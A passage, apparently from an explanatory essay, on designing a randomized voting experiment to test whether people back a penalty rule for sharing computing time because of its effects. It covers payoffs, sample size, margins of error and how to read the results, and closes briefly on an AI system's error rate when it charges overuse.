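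A designer who isn't sure whether people's judgement of a rule depends on its consequences can randomly split them into two groups. One group supposes that the rule would have the effect its supporters hope for, and the other supposes that it would have no effect. If support is about the same in both groups, people are mostly judging the rule itself. If it differs a lot, the rule is a good candidate for a trial, provided the trial wouldn't seriously harm anyone.

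### A protocol for two rules

Suppose an AI system has proposed two rules for sharing computing time among five people. Both give each person the same share, worth 30 points a round, and let anyone take up to four extra hours. Each extra hour earns the person who takes it 3 points but slows down the others' work, so each of them loses 1.5 points. The first rule has no penalty for taking extra hours. Under the second, people lose 4 points for each extra hour they take, and all five lose 2 points a round to fund the scheme.

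| Rule | Each person's points if nobody takes extra | Each person's points if everyone takes four extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 30 | 18 |
| Shares with a penalty | 28 | 0 |

Without the penalty, a lone overuser earns 42 points, so selfish people take the extra hours and everyone ends up with 18. With the penalty, a lone overuser earns 24, which is less than the 28 they would get by sticking to their share.

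Consider a voter who cares only about points and would overuse only if there were no penalty. Each other member who overuses costs them 6 points. If they expect $m_0$ of the other four to overuse without the penalty and $m_1$ with it, they should vote for the penalty when

$$28 - 6m_1 > 42 - 6m_0, \quad \text{or} \quad m_0 - m_1 > \frac{14}{6} \approx 2.3.$$

They gain 4 points a round if the penalty stops three of the others and lose 2 points if it stops only two. A designer who asks voters how many others they expect the penalty to stop can therefore see whether a vote against it makes sense given that expectation.

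The study needs 300 people and has five steps:

1. **Form the groups.** Divide people at random into 60 groups of five. Half of the groups will try the penalty first and half will try it second. Within each half, 15 groups read about a "penalty" and 15 about an "overuse charge". Both descriptions give the same amounts and explain that the money leaves the group.
2. **Vote and forecast.** Before playing, everyone votes in secret. They then forecast how many people in a typical group will overuse under each rule, and earn money for accuracy.
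3. **Try both rules.** Each group plays under one rule and then the other, each time until overuse and earnings have settled or the group reaches a limit set in advance.
4. **Vote and forecast again.** Nobody sees how the others voted.
5. **Apply a rule.** The computer draws one of each group's two ballots, so both are worth taking seriously. In a random half of the groups, the majority on that ballot decides the rule for ten more paid rounds. In the other half, the computer picks the rule at random. Everyone knows these odds from the start.

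### How precise the results are

With 300 independent votes, a result of 50 percent has a margin of error of 5.7 points. But members of a group go through the same trial, so their second votes will resemble each other. Someone whose group collapsed into overuse has probably voted like the other four. If $n$ people are in groups of $m$, and the correlation between votes in the same group is $\rho$, the number of independent votes they are worth is about

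$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{300}{1 + 4 \times 0.2} \approx 167,$$

where 0.2 is an assumed correlation that a pilot study should check. The margin of error is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{167}} \approx 7.6 \text{ points}.$$

If everyone in a group always voted the same way, the 300 votes would give only as much information as 60 independent votes. People cast the first ballot before they meet their group, so its margin of error is still 5.7 points.

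Adding groups reduces the margin of error much more than making them bigger. The same 300 people in 30 groups of ten would provide about as much information as 107 independent votes, with a margin of 9.5 points. With groups of five, the designer would need 139 groups to reduce the margin to 5 points.

Researchers make similar corrections in large surveys. Anthropic's survey had 51,993 participants. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 0.43 percentage points, but Anthropic reports 0.6, probably because the survey had to weight people from different states unequally. A simple random sample about half as large would have the same margin. Hitzig and colleagues widened their margins because each person had judged many answers.

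Comparisons between parts of the study are less precise than the overall result:

- **Between the two names.** Each name has only 150 voters. The gap in support has a margin of about 11 points in the first vote and 15 in the second.
- **Between the two votes.** Suppose support rises from 40 to 58 percent because 26 percent of people switch to the penalty and 8 percent switch away from it. The rise of 18 points has a margin of about 8.
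- **Between chosen and imposed rules.** Perhaps 20 groups will get the penalty by voting and 15 will have it imposed. If about two-thirds of their members voted for it, the study can reliably detect only a difference of around 30 points in how many of these supporters overuse.

The study is therefore big enough to show a large change of opinion, but too small to rule out a moderate benefit from letting people choose. A designer who mainly wants to measure that benefit should keep the override and recruit several hundred groups. If measuring it isn't necessary, the designer can leave out the override and let every group's vote count.

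### Reading the results

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Most people support the penalty in both votes and under both names | They want it, or at least the results it brings | Adopt it for similar groups |
| Most reject it both times, although their second forecasts are accurate | They object to something other than its effect on overuse | Ask what they object to, and look for another rule |
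| Most reject it both times and still expect it to fail | The trial was too short, or people don't trust what they saw | Show them the results from all groups and vote again |
| Support rises after the trial, and so does the expected effect | Many first votes rested on wrong forecasts | Adopt it provisionally, with a date for another vote |
| Support rises, but forecasts stay the same | People got used to the penalty, or it was less unpleasant than they feared | Compare them with people who only read a report of the trial |
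| Support falls after the trial | The penalty cost some people more than they expected | Check who lost, and whether the losses were shrinking |
| The name changes the result only in the first vote | People were using the name to guess how the rule works | Rely on the second vote, and explain the rule better |
| The name changes the result in both votes | Some people react to the name itself | Report both results, and expect the official name to matter |
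| The order of the trials changes the result | Behaviour hadn't settled, or people were reacting to a general decline | Run longer trials |
| The penalty reduces overuse only where the group's vote counted | Its success depends on people having chosen it | Don't impose it elsewhere on this evidence |

Suppose support for the penalty rises from 40 to 58 percent after the trial, and people's average forecast of how many others it will deter rises from 1.4 to 3.1. The average forecast is now above the 2.3 needed to make the penalty worthwhile, so learning about other people is a good explanation for the change in the vote. The explanation is stronger if most of the people who switched also raised their forecasts. The first vote still matters, because people who join later without a trial will probably start with the same doubts.

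Now suppose the wording changes the result of the vote. After the trial, 60 percent support the rule when it is called an "overuse charge", and 42 percent support it when it is called a "penalty". The 18-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of 15 points, so the name probably makes some difference, but the true gap could be from 3 to 33 points. The designer should report both figures rather than their average, and use the 42 percent to predict a real vote if the rule will be known as a penalty.

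Several patterns can also appear at once. For example, if support rises only in groups that tried the penalty second, those groups may have welcomed it because overuse had just become so bad. The designer should choose the main comparisons before collecting data, because with this many possible patterns, one is likely to appear by chance.

The same design works for a rule that an AI system follows, such as whether it may decide on its own who has overused the server. Groups would try two versions of the trained system, and the designer would record what both the system and the people did. Suppose the system wrongly charges honest members for four extra hours 5 percent of the time. Each of them loses an average of 0.8 points a round, far less than the 10 points they gain from the penalty. But if all of those mistakes affect the same person, that person loses 4 points a round, and four people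 who have never seen the system make a mistake can outvote them.
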